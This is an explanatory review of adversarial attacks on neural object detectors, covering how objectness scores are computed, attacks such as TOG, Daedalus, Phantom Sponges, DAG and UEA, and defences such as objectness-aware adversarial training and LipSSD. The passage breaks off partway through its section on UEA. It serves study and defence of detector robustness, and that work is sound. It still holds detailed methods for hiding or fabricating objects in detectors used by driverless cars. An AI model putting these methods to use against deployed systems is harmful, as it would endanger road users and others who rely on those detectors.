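# Adversarial perturbations on objects and on backgrounds in object detection, and how objectness estimates locate the target

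## How a detector decides that an object is present, and how it can be made to err

An object detector finds the objects in an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driverless cars, surveillance cameras and inspection systems depend on detectors. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, and as with other neural networks, a small, deliberately computed change to the pixel values can make them fail on an image that looks normal to a person. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation.

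An image classifier gives one label for the whole image, whereas an object detector ties each prediction to a location. The position of a perturbation therefore becomes a separate choice for the attacker, who can alter pixels on the objects, in the background, or anywhere in the image. The effect of each choice depends on how the detector computes boxes from pixels, and especially on how it decides whether an object is present.

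### From pixels to boxes

Most detectors have three parts, described in *Detection Head*, a glossary page from Ultralytics, the company that maintains many of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors. The backbone, a convolutional network or a vision transformer, turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers in which each cell summarises an area of the image. The neck merges fine maps with coarse ones so that every map carries both detail and context. The head uses the merged maps to produce a candidate at every cell, with four numbers that place a box and one score for each class. Predicting those four numbers is called box regression. In older designs they shift and resize a template box, called an anchor, while in newer ones they are the distances from the cell's centre to the four edges of the box.

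An image of 640 × 640 pixels typically yields grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, which gives 8,400 candidates even if the image contains only three objects. Much of detection therefore consists of discarding candidates. A confidence threshold removes most of them, but several candidates for the same object usually remain. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats the process with the highest-scoring box left.

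Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors, gives the usual YOLO limit as 0.65, so NMS deletes the box with the lower score. If the offset is 25 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.6 and NMS keeps both boxes. Because NMS depends on the boxes' geometry as well as their scores, an attacker can tamper with either.

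Two-stage detectors filter candidate boxes before classifying them. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (2015), whose first stage is a region proposal network (RPN). At each position of the feature map, the RPN uses nine anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, and predicts box coordinates and two scores, "object" and "not object", for each. A map with about 2,400 positions has about 21,600 anchors. Only the best few hundred become proposals for the second stage, which classifies each one and refines its box. One-stage detectors such as SSD and the YOLO family skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes across the whole image at once.

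*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, a detection transformer that outputs a fixed number of predictions. Training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, which discourages duplicates, so DETR does not need NMS.

### Objectness and what stands in for it

Objectness is an estimate of how likely it is that a box or a pixel contains an object, whatever its class. *Faster R-CNN* defines it more strictly in a footnote, as "membership to a set of object classes vs. background". Under this definition, training a network on pictures of cars and people does not teach it to give a high score to a fallen tree.

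In a two-stage detector, the RPN's "object" score is the objectness. Older YOLO models have no RPN but also compute an objectness score. *YolOOD* (2022) describes each YOLOv5 candidate as 4 + 1 + N values, with four for the box, one for objectness, and one for each of the N classes. *Phantom Sponges* (2022) explains how the detector uses these scores to filter candidates. The objectness score represents the probability that the box holds any object, and each class score represents the probability of that class given that there is an object. The detector keeps a candidate only if its objectness exceeds the threshold and the product of its objectness and best class score does too. At a threshold of 0.25, a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a best class score of 0.8 passes both tests, since the product is 0.72. If an attacker lowers the objectness to 0.2, the box fails the first test regardless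 of its class scores.

Many detectors have no separate objectness score. SSD, YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26, for example, output only class scores and box values. In such detectors, class confidence serves as the measure of objectness, according to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). An attacker who wants the object to go undetected therefore has to keep the score of every object class below the detection threshold. If the attack lowers only the "dog" score, the "cat" score may stay above the threshold, and the detector will still output a box, but with the wrong label.

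DETR decides whether an object is present as part of classification. It has more prediction slots, called object queries, than most pictures have objects. *MDETR* (2021) explains that DETR has an extra class for "no object" and is trained to predict it for every query without a match. Since the class probabilities for each query add up to one, raising "no object" lowers all the real classes together. This gives an attacker much of the convenience of a single objectness score, but the attacker has to raise "no object" separately for each query.

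As of 2026, a separate objectness output is found mostly in older one-stage models. Ultralytics says that YOLOv1 through YOLOv5 have one. YOLOX, a 2021 model from outside the company, also has one, which *YOLOCS* (2023) describes as part of the branch that predicts the box. The company's newest released model is YOLO26. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's dense head outputs as many values as there are classes, plus four, for each of 8,400 locations, so none of them is left for objectness. Its successor, YOLO27, is due later in 2026, with no fixed date. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, revised September 2026), an overview, reports that the two larger versions of YOLO27 will use object queries, as DETR does.

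Older models are still in use, however. Faster R-CNN still includes the RPN, and *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a paper on defending against patches, tests it alongside YOLOv8 and its successors. YOLOv5 is also still used as a test model, but its name alone doesn't show which head it has. According to Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained*, the company's separate YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 repositories keep the original anchor-based heads, while its main software package ships variants of both with the head of YOLOv8, which Ultralytics' *YOLOv3 and YOLOv3u* describes as "objectness-free". Readers of a claim that an attack lowered YOLOv5's objectness therefore need to check which variant was tested. The use of the term has also changed, and *ARMOR* (2026), on defending aerial car detection, uses "objectness score" as another name for the model's confidence.

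Objectness has returned in detectors without a fixed list of classes. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) describes a model whose classes are unknown during training. Its head therefore predicts only foreground or background, and the model then labels each object by comparing it with text descriptions. *SAM 3* (2025), a model that segments whatever concept the user names, uses a score loosely related to objectness. This score estimates whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image, and the model multiplies each object's score by it.

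Jocher and colleagues presented YOLO26 with an NMS-free head as the default. A later software release, Ultralytics' *New Release* for version 8.4.142, made the head that needs NMS the default for accuracy, so attacks on NMS still apply to the newest released YOLO.

### Training losses and the attack problem

A detector learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows with its errors. Nguyen and colleagues write the loss as a weighted sum of three parts. With hats for predictions, the parts for one predicted box are

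$$L_{clf} = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} s_i \log \hat{s}_i$$

$$L_{obj} = -p \log \hat{p} - (1-p)\log(1-\hat{p})$$

$$L_{reg} = \sum_{k \in \{x,\,y,\,h,\,w\}} (b_k-\hat{b}_k)^2$$

The classification loss compares the predicted scores of the C classes with the true label. The objectness loss is a binary cross-entropy, in which p is 1 if the box holds an object and 0 if it does not. For a real object, a predicted objectness of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and one of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The regression loss adds up the squared errors in the box's position (x and y), height (h) and width (w). Many variants exist, such as smooth L1 in place of squared errors, and a detector without an objectness output has no objectness loss. Faster R-CNN has two sets of terms because, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, its RPN is trained jointly with the rest of the model and has its own object-or-not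 loss and box loss.

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights. An attack does the reverse. In the survey's notation, x is the image, y the correct output, Θ the weights and δ the perturbation, and the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L_{adv}(x+\delta, y; \Theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x+\delta, x) < \epsilon$$

where d measures the size of the change and ε is the budget. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, write the same problem as a maximisation, which amounts to a change of sign. The common way to solve it is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves all pixels a small step in the favourable direction, clips the result back into the budget, and repeats.

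The choice of adversarial loss determines the attack's aim. Maximising the detector's training loss causes errors of no particular kind. Lowering the objectness of candidate boxes makes the detector miss objects, and raising it makes the detector report objects that aren't there. To make the detector mislabel an object, the attacker minimises the training loss with a false label in place of the true one.

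Restricting the attack to a region adds one more constraint. The perturbation δ becomes m · δ, where the mask m is 1 at every pixel the attacker may change and 0 elsewhere. The mask can select the objects, the background, or the whole image, which leaves the attack unrestricted. Every perturbation allowed under a mask is also allowed without one at the same ε, so a perfect optimiser with full knowledge of the detector could never do better with a mask than without. If a restricted attack does better in an experiment, the reason must be a limited number of steps or queries, a different measure of visibility, or a test on a detector other than the one used to compute the perturbation.

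Budgets come in several kinds. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. Nguyen and colleagues use a limit of 10/255 in their own experiments, which means 10 brightness levels out of 255, and call it typical. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) averages over the image instead:

$$PSNR = 10\log_{10}\frac{MAX^2}{MSE}$$

Here MAX is the highest pixel value in the image and MSE is the mean squared change per pixel. PSNR is measured in decibels, and higher values mean less distortion. If every pixel of a grey image with a maximum of 255 changes by 10 levels, the PSNR is 28.1 decibels. If only a tenth of the pixels change by 10 levels, the PSNR rises to 38.1 decibels, but the L-infinity norm of the change is still 10.

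Restricting the perturbation to a smaller region therefore improves the PSNR automatically, but may not make it harder to notice. In the survey's measurements on Faster R-CNN, DPatch, an attack that pastes a small square of unrestricted colours into the image, scored 36.1 decibels. EBAD, which spreads faint noise over the whole picture under the 10/255 limit, scored 31.8. The square is the smaller distortion by PSNR, yet Nguyen and colleagues say that people easily recognise such patches.

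The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and must either query it many times or compute the perturbation on a substitute and hope that it transfers. White-box attacks can be far more effective. When Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on 500 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, one YOLOv3 variant lost 43% of its accuracy score to perturbations computed on itself, the largest white-box loss among the seven detectors. It lost only 4.4% on average to perturbations computed on the other six, the smallest black-box loss.

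### Kinds of error and choices of region

The errors an attacker can aim for fall into three types:

- **Vanishing**: the detector misses an object that is there, a false negative.
- **Fabrication**: it reports an object that is not there, a false positive.
- **Miscategorisation**: it finds the object but gives it the wrong class.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe attacks on speed, which create so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression (NMS) slows down. Attacks can also misplace boxes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which tests vision-language models that write out a box as text, sorts failures by position: no usable box, a box around the attacker's patch, or a box around neither the patch nor the target.

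The survey sorts attacks into three categories by the region of the image they perturb. On-object attacks focus on the pixels of foreground objects, on-background attacks focus on the remaining pixels, and unrestricted attacks may use the whole image. The survey names two ways to locate the objects before an on-object attack. A person can mark them by hand, or the attacker can estimate the objectness of each pixel from the detector's features or outputs. UEA, an attack from 2019, uses the second method and derives pixel weights from region proposals.

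A perturbation's location does not determine its shape. A patch, which is a small perturbation of fixed shape, can sit on an object or beside it, and an on-object attack can also cover the full outline of every object. On-object patches have the practical advantage that an attacker can print them on stickers, posters or clothes.

The main table in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists 23 attacks, of which 16 are unrestricted, six are on-object and one is on-background. The on-background attack, from Li and colleagues (2018), uses small patches to raise the number of false detections. Nguyen and colleagues write that on-object attacks serve to cause vanishing and miscategorisation, but their table supports only the claim about vanishing. Four of the six on-object attacks aim at vanishing and two at errors of any kind, while every attack that aims specifically at miscategorisation is unrestricted.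 The link between region and error seems to reflect researchers' usual choices more than a fixed rule.

Altered background pixels can create a false box on the background, and they can also hide an object they do not touch, because the detector's output for an object can depend on pixels outside it. The part of the image that can influence a given output is called its receptive field. One 3 × 3 convolution computes each value from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, a second widens that to 5 × 5, and every reduction in resolution makes later layers cover more of the image. In YOLOv5 and its successors, the backbone ends with a pooling block that covers up to 13 × 13 cells, according to *YOLO Architecture Explained*. At 32 pixels per cell, that is 416 pixels across in a 640-pixel image, not counting the wider area that already influences each cell. YOLO11 and YOLO26 add attention layers, which can link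 cells at any distance.

A detector's score for a pedestrian 60 pixels wide depends in part on the road and shopfronts around them, because the receptive field extends beyond the pedestrian's outline. The gradient of that score is therefore generally not zero outside the outline, and an attacker can follow it to perturb the background. If the field stopped at the outline, the gradient would be exactly zero at every background pixel, and no background perturbation could change the score. Experiments have to measure how strong the background's influence is. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN resists local perturbations better than YOLOv4 partly because its features have a smaller receptive field, but they offer this to explain someone else's finding and do not vary the receptive field themselves.

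### What average precision counts

Most studies report the damage as a fall in mean average precision (mAP). The calculation for one class starts by ranking all predicted boxes by confidence. A box is correct if it overlaps a real object enough, often with an IoU of at least 0.5. Each object can match only one box, the one with the highest confidence if several qualify. Each rank then has a precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and a recall (the share of objects found so far). Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The usual all-point interpolation first smooths the curve by replacing each precision value with the highest one at the same or greater recall. The mAP is the average of AP over classes and, on COCO, also over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

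Suppose there are two objects, and the detector finds them with scores of 0.9 and 0.8.

| Boxes in order of score | Precision when the first and second object are found | AP |
|---|---|---|
| object 0.9, object 0.8 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| **false 0.95**, object 0.9, object 0.8 | 1/2 and 2/3 | 0.67 |
| object 0.9, object 0.8, **false 0.3** | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| object 0.9 (the other has vanished) | 1, second never found | 0.5 |
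| **false 0.97**, **false 0.95**, object 0.9, object 0.8 | 1/3 and 1/2 | 0.5 |

When the false box scores 0.95, interpolation raises the first precision value from 1/2 to 2/3, and the area is 0.67. The false box at 0.3 ranks below both objects, where recall is already complete, so it does not lower AP, and neither would a hundred like it. If one of the two objects vanishes, half of the recall range is lost and AP falls to 0.5. Two false boxes that score above both objects also reduce AP to 0.5, so that value alone does not show whether the attack hid an object or created false detections.

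This effect is a little weaker on real test sets, because the ranking runs over the whole dataset and a false box at 0.3 will often outrank some correct but low-scoring detection in another picture. False boxes can still leave mAP unchanged, however. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) added duplicate boxes with 90% confidence to perfect output on COCO, where the correct boxes had 100%, and the result still had a perfect mAP. *Fluently Lying* computes mAP from all boxes with a score of at least 0.001, but counts detections from 0.25 upwards, the usual YOLO setting. At that setting, the false box at 0.3 would appear on the user's screen even though the AP is 1.

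mAP alone, then, does not count false positives. Nor does a low mAP prove that objects vanished. *BadDet+* (2026), on attacks that plant a hidden trigger during training, re-examined an earlier method that had used low mAP as its evidence of success. On Faster R-CNN that method brought mAP down to 3.75, but its success rate at making objects disappear was only 44%. The remedy is to report the errors separately. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, does so: beside the fall in mAP, it reports that its patch made the detector miss 41% of the objects and produce about one false box per image.

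## Attacking the objectness score directly (TOG, 2020)

The most direct way to make a detector miss objects, or report objects that aren't there, is to change the score that decides whether an object is present. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient", presents a family of attacks built on this idea. The attacks aim for different errors, and none is restricted to a region of the image, so they show how much an attacker can control through the loss alone.

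### One update rule, several losses

TOG is a form of projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from the clean image x and repeats the step

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t - \alpha\,\Gamma\left(\nabla_{x'_t} L^*\right)\right]$$

Here L* is the loss for the chosen error. The function Γ keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step α, and Π clips the result to keep each value within ε of the original. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Chow and colleagues set α to 0.008 and ε to 0.031, or about 2 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attack runs for at most ten steps and stops early if the detector makes the desired error.

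For vanishing, the attacker computes the loss as if the correct answer were an image without any objects. Most terms of YOLOv3's training loss apply only to candidates matched with a real object, so they drop out. Apart from a constant weight, what remains is the objectness loss for empty boxes:

$$L_{obj}(x', \emptyset) = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} \log(1-\hat{C}_i)$$

S is the number of candidate boxes and Ĉ is the objectness score of each. Lowering the loss pushes every objectness score towards zero, so the detector discards all its candidates.

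A later paper from the same group, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, uses exactly the same loss for fabrication and reverses the direction of the step:

$$\text{vanishing:}\quad x'_t - \alpha\,\Gamma\left(\nabla L_{obj}(x'_t,\emptyset)\right) \qquad \text{fabrication:}\quad x'_t + \alpha\,\Gamma\left(\nabla L_{obj}(x'_t,\emptyset)\right)$$

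Raising the loss raises the objectness scores, and empty boxes start to pass as objects. Neither formula contains a mask. On a YOLOv3 model trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with 20 object classes, the vanishing attack changed 98.3% of the pixels and the fabrication attack 98.4%. Structural similarity to the clean image, where 1 means identical, was 0.877 and 0.873. The error turned into its opposite while the region and the distortion stayed practically the same. (The original *TOG* report defined fabrication differently, as maximising the whole training loss against the detector's own clean output, so the exact mirror image belongs to the later version.)

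Candidates with higher objectness scores have more influence on the attack. Objectness is a sigmoid of a raw network output, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that output is the score itself, Ĉ, so a candidate at 0.9 has ninety times the weight of one at 0.01. In a vanishing attack, the boxes on real objects therefore mainly determine the first steps, even though the pixels that change can lie anywhere. In a fabrication attack, the scores of those boxes can rise only slightly, so the new detections come from the empty candidates, whose weight grows as their scores rise.

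To make the detector mislabel objects, the attacker takes its output on the clean image, replaces the class labels with false ones, and perturbs the image to minimise the full training loss against that altered output. The objectness and box terms keep the boxes in place while the class term changes the labels. Each false label can be the second most probable class or the least probable one. In one picture of a person on a bicycle, the detector reported a dog and a horse when the attack used the second most probable classes, and two buses when it used the least probable.

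TOG also has a universal version, which computes a single perturbation that hides objects in any image. The attacker goes through 12,800 training images 50 times, adding small steps to the perturbation and clipping it to the limit. This took eight hours for a small YOLOv3 model. Adding the perturbation to a new image then took 0.0014 seconds, against 0.37 seconds for a vanishing attack computed for that image. The universal version is weaker. On COCO, it lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 54.9 to 12.7, whereas the per-image attack lowered it to 0.5.

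The literature uses the word "objectness" for two different roles in an attack. TOG attacks the objectness score itself and may change any pixel that influences it. UEA and similar methods use an estimate of objectness to choose where to perturb, while their loss may concern class labels or internal features. An attack could combine the two, but TOG's results don't show whether concentrating the perturbation on objects helps.

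### The original results and a later re-run

In the original tests, TOG reduced the detectors' mAP to close to zero. The table gives mAP for the later version, followed by results from a re-run by Nguyen and colleagues for their survey. The re-run used the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017, an L-infinity limit of 10/255 and ten iterations. The percentages are recomputed from the mAP values.

| Test | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication |
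|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, YOLOv3, VOC | 83.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chow and colleagues, Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Chow and colleagues, YOLOv3, COCO | 54.2 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, YOLOv3, COCO | 52.8 | 21.7 (−58.9%) | 32.1 (−39.2%) | 38.3 (−27.5%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Faster R-CNN, COCO | 58.1 | 25.8 (−55.6%) | 40.2 (−30.8%) | 45.0 (−22.5%) |

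Two of the survey's percentages do not match its mAP values. The 14.77% drop for fabrication on Faster R-CNN is the result of dividing by YOLOv3's clean score of 52.8 instead of Faster R-CNN's 58.1. The 60.22% untargeted drop on YOLOv3 would fit an mAP of 21.0 rather than 21.7. Neither error changes the order of the attacks.

The gap between the original results and the re-run is much larger than these slips, and the budget can't explain it, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed slightly larger changes over the same number of steps. They rewrote the attack from its published description in another software framework, used other pretrained weights, and warn that their results may therefore differ from the originals. Their single-step results also suggest that the later steps added little to the rewritten vanishing attack. On Faster R-CNN, one step brought mAP down to 44.8, and nine more lowered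 it only to 40.2. The re-run is useful for comparing attacks under one set of rules, but it probably understates TOG's effectiveness.

The smaller drops in mAP for fabrication also do not show that it is the weakest attack. False boxes lower mAP only when they outrank correct ones, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many false boxes appeared. Chow and colleagues did plot the number of detections at every confidence threshold. Vanishing reduced it sharply, fabrication raised it sharply, and mislabelling left it almost unchanged. The near-zero mAP values in the first three rows are not enough to distinguish the attacks without these counts.

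Perturbations transferred unevenly between detectors. Untargeted perturbations computed on SSD512, a version of SSD for larger images, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.4 to 36.0. Those computed on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD512's mAP only from 79.8 to 78.1, although both models use the same backbone. The type of error could also change between detectors. In one example, a perturbation meant to make SSD300 mislabel objects caused SSD512 to produce false boxes instead.

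### Why empty boxes become false detections

A fabrication attack can use the thousands of candidate boxes that the detector already generates for every image. For a 416 × 416 image, YOLOv3 uses grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells with three boxes per cell, which makes 10,647 candidates. In *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019), YOLOv3 returned 812 boxes for 100 clean COCO photographs, or about eight per image. It discarded the rest, most of them on empty background, and an attacker only has to raise their scores above the threshold. This is also why small background patches can produce false positives, as Li and colleagues showed in 2018.

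High scores alone do not get all these boxes past NMS, however. On the finest grid, neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels with that offset have an IoU of 0.85, so NMS deletes one of them. If both shrink to 10 by 10 pixels, their IoU falls to 0.11 and both survive. Daedalus, the attack designed by Wang and colleagues, therefore raises confidence and shrinks boxes at the same time. For the classes under attack, it minimises the average over all candidates of

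$$\left(\hat{C}_i \cdot \hat{p}_i - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2$$

where p̂ is the candidate's highest class score, w and h are the box's width and height, and W and H are those of the image. The first term falls as confidence approaches 1, and the second falls as the box gets smaller. Wang and colleagues also tried to penalise the overlap of every pair of boxes directly, but this took 2,376 seconds per image instead of 1,337 and succeeded less often at high attack strengths.

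On the same 100 photographs, the attacked detector returned 286,469 boxes, about 2,865 per image. Between 90% and 99.9% of the boxes were false, depending on the settings. Many of these rates come from only ten images per setting, but the effect is large. Discarding boxes below a minimum size, an obvious defence, barely changed the false positive rate or mAP in a test on ten attacked images.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version that tries to change as few pixels as possible, but at most attack strengths it still had to change most of them. They attribute this to each grid cell making its own predictions, so cells over untouched pixels may still give normal results. Filling the whole image with false boxes therefore works better with an unrestricted perturbation, while a single false box may need only a local one.

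The attack in *Phantom Sponges* also floods NMS with boxes, but it does so to slow the detector down. If no box overlaps another enough to be deleted, NMS has to compare every pair. For n boxes that is n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 40 million for 9,000. The paper calls this growth factorial, but it is quadratic. The attack trains one universal perturbation on 1,500 driving images with a three-part loss. The first part raises the confidence of rejected candidates only as far as the threshold, the second shrinks the boxes, and the third favors perturbations that leave the original objects detected.

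On 500 other driving images, YOLOv5 normally passed 80 candidates to NMS. A moderate perturbation raised this to 9,000, while the detector still found 77% of the objects it had found before. A stronger perturbation, trained without the loss term that preserves the original detections, raised it to 19,200, and the detector still found 18% of the objects. On video, the stronger perturbation cut processing from about 40 frames per second to 16.

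The loss also affected where the false objects appeared. When it protected the original detections, the false objects were concentrated at the sides of the image, away from the centre where vehicles usually are. Without that protection, they covered the whole image. The optimisation converged on the sides without a mask, because real objects occupied the rest of the image. This approach worked less well on PASCAL VOC, where objects appear in less predictable places. The moderate setting produced only 3,000 candidates and preserved 72% of the objects.

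The stronger perturbation had a different effect on other detectors. It left only 10 candidates per image on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, and the detectors found just 10% and 5% of the original objects. *Phantom Sponges* counts this as failed transfer, which is correct for an attack on speed. It would still be a serious failure for a driver, because a perturbation meant to flood the detector hid nearly every object. The noise may simply have been heavy enough to obscure the objects.

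### Which loss does the damage

The attacks described so far suggest that objectness is a weak point, but they don't show how it compares with the other parts of the detector's output. Choi and Tian (2022) made that comparison in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, using YOLOv4, which has a separate objectness score. They computed perturbations from the objectness loss, the class loss, the box loss and the sum of all three, and tested them on driving scenes from KITTI and the traffic-related part of COCO. With ten steps and a limit of 8 brightness levels, mAP fell by the following number of points:

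| Loss under attack | KITTI (clean mAP 80.10) | COCO traffic (clean mAP 66.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Box position | 10.66 | 3.24 |
| Class | 9.59 | 3.58 |
| Objectness | 55.83 | 47.08 |
| All three | 55.48 | 46.88 |

Choi and Tian call the objectness attack 45.17% more effective on KITTI and 43.50% more effective on the traffic images. These figures are the differences, in mAP points, between the drop caused by the objectness attack and the drop caused by the stronger of the class and box attacks (55.83 − 10.66 and 47.08 − 3.58). The objectness attack lowered mAP about 5 times as much on KITTI and 13 times as much on the traffic images. Adding the class and box losses did not make it more effective.

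The sample images show many false positives under the objectness attack, which may be due to its loss. The attack maximises the objectness loss against the true labels, which lowers the scores of boxes on objects and raises the scores of boxes on background. Background boxes are far more numerous, so false boxes can easily outnumber missed objects. The mAP values do not separate the damage from these two kinds of error.

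As a defence, Choi and Tian propose objectness-aware adversarial training. For each training image, they make three attacked copies, one from each loss, each in a single step of 4 brightness levels. They keep the copy with the highest total loss and update the network on both it and the clean image. They also train a model only on copies made from the objectness loss.

The ordinary model had an mAP of 28.4 on KITTI against a ten-step objectness attack with the same limit. Training on the worst of the three copies raised this to 42.3, and training on the objectness copies alone raised it to 49.4. On the traffic images, the ordinary model scored 22.2 and the worst-of-three method 34.8. But training on attacks from the ordinary combined loss reached 34.6, so targeting objectness specifically made almost no difference on that dataset. Choi and Tian do not report how the trained models perform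 on clean images, so it is unknown whether the defence reduces accuracy on them.

### Limiting how far the scores can move

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the attacks used in training. LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues published in July 2026, instead limits how strongly the detector can react to any small change. A function g is L-Lipschitz if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \leq L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

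so a perturbation of a given size can move the output by at most L times that size. The constants of successive layers multiply, and if every layer has a constant of 1, so does the whole network. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt nearly all of SSD from such layers, including the part that predicts classes, but left the part that predicts box positions unconstrained. Since SSD's class scores stand in for objectness, they are what a vanishing or fabrication attack has to move.

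The tests used all three targeted TOG attacks with 50 iterations. The values are mAP at an IoU of 0.5. ε limits the L2 norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes over the whole image.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ε = 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| VOC, ε = 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
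| KITTI, ε = 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 21.1 | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| KITTI, ε = 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 |

The protection lowered accuracy on clean images by three points on KITTI and by 22 points on VOC, which has 20 classes. A variant with looser limits scored 65.1 on clean VOC images, 24.1 under fabrication attacks and 19.5 under vanishing attacks. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD, but detection takes no longer.

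These budgets are also small compared with those in the original TOG tests. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, an L2 norm of 3 changes each value by about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, whereas TOG allowed changes of up to 8 levels. For the 1024 × 1024 KITTI images, a norm of 1 changes each value by only about 0.14 levels, although an attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels. When Lébé and colleagues raised the KITTI budget to 3, LipSSD fell to 46.3 under fabrication but only to 64.9 under vanishing. The ordinary SSD fell to 5.7 and 1.6, respectively.

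Lébé and colleagues also combined the looser variant with adversarial training on class and box attacks, and compared it with an ordinary SSD trained in the same way. On VOC, with a budget of 5, the combination gained 15 points against attacks that mislabel objects, but only 3.6 against those that fabricate objects and 1.6 against those that make objects vanish.

Mostly unstructured noise was enough to fabricate false boxes on the ordinary SSD. The successful fabrication perturbations on LipSSD were instead concentrated around car-like shapes in the KITTI examples and runway-like shapes in images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches.

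## Turning proposal scores into a map of where the objects are (UEA, 2019)

The Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA) uses objectness to locate the target, whereas TOG attacks the objectness score itself. UEA turns the scores of a region proposal network into a map of the image and concentrates its attack on the features where the map has high values. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* to improve on an earlier attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which was slow and had little effect on detectors of a different design. The work appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2019, so later papers give that year.

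### DAG and the importance of the backbone

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, built DAG around the second stage of Faster R-CNN, which classifies the proposals. The attacker gives each proposal a false label and minimises

$$L_{DAG} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(x', t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x', t_n)\right]$$

where x′ is the altered image, t_n is a proposal, and f is its raw score for the true label l_n or the false label l′_n. Each step uses only the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly. The attack ends when none are left or after 150 steps, and on average it needed between 41 and 47.

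Changing the image also changes the proposals, and the detector may classify the new ones correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the overlap limit for NMS inside the RPN from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. Almost any new box then lies within a few pixels of one already under attack. Of these proposals, they kept only those that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and score above 0.1 for its class. DAG's loss is thus already concentrated on objects, although its perturbation can change pixels anywhere in the image.

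DAG reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone, a 16-layer convolutional network, from 69.1 to 5.9 on PASCAL VOC 2007. The same perturbations lowered the mAP of a second VGG16 model, trained on more data, from 72.1 to 48.1. They lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a ZFNet backbone only from 58.7 to 56.4.

A shared backbone mattered more than a shared task. Perturbations computed on a VGG16 segmentation network, which labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, lowered the VGG16 detector from 68.9 to 56.3 on another test set. Perturbations from the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.6. DAG still transfers poorly between backbones on newer models. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), its success rate was 16.2% when tested across backbones, compared with 74% to 84% for the newer attack in that paper.

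### A generator trained with four losses

DAG solves a new optimisation problem for every image. Wei and colleagues instead train a generator, a network that takes a clean image and outputs an altered one in a single pass. Their objective has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{cGAN} + \alpha L_{L_2} + \beta L_{DAG} + \epsilon L_{Fea}$$

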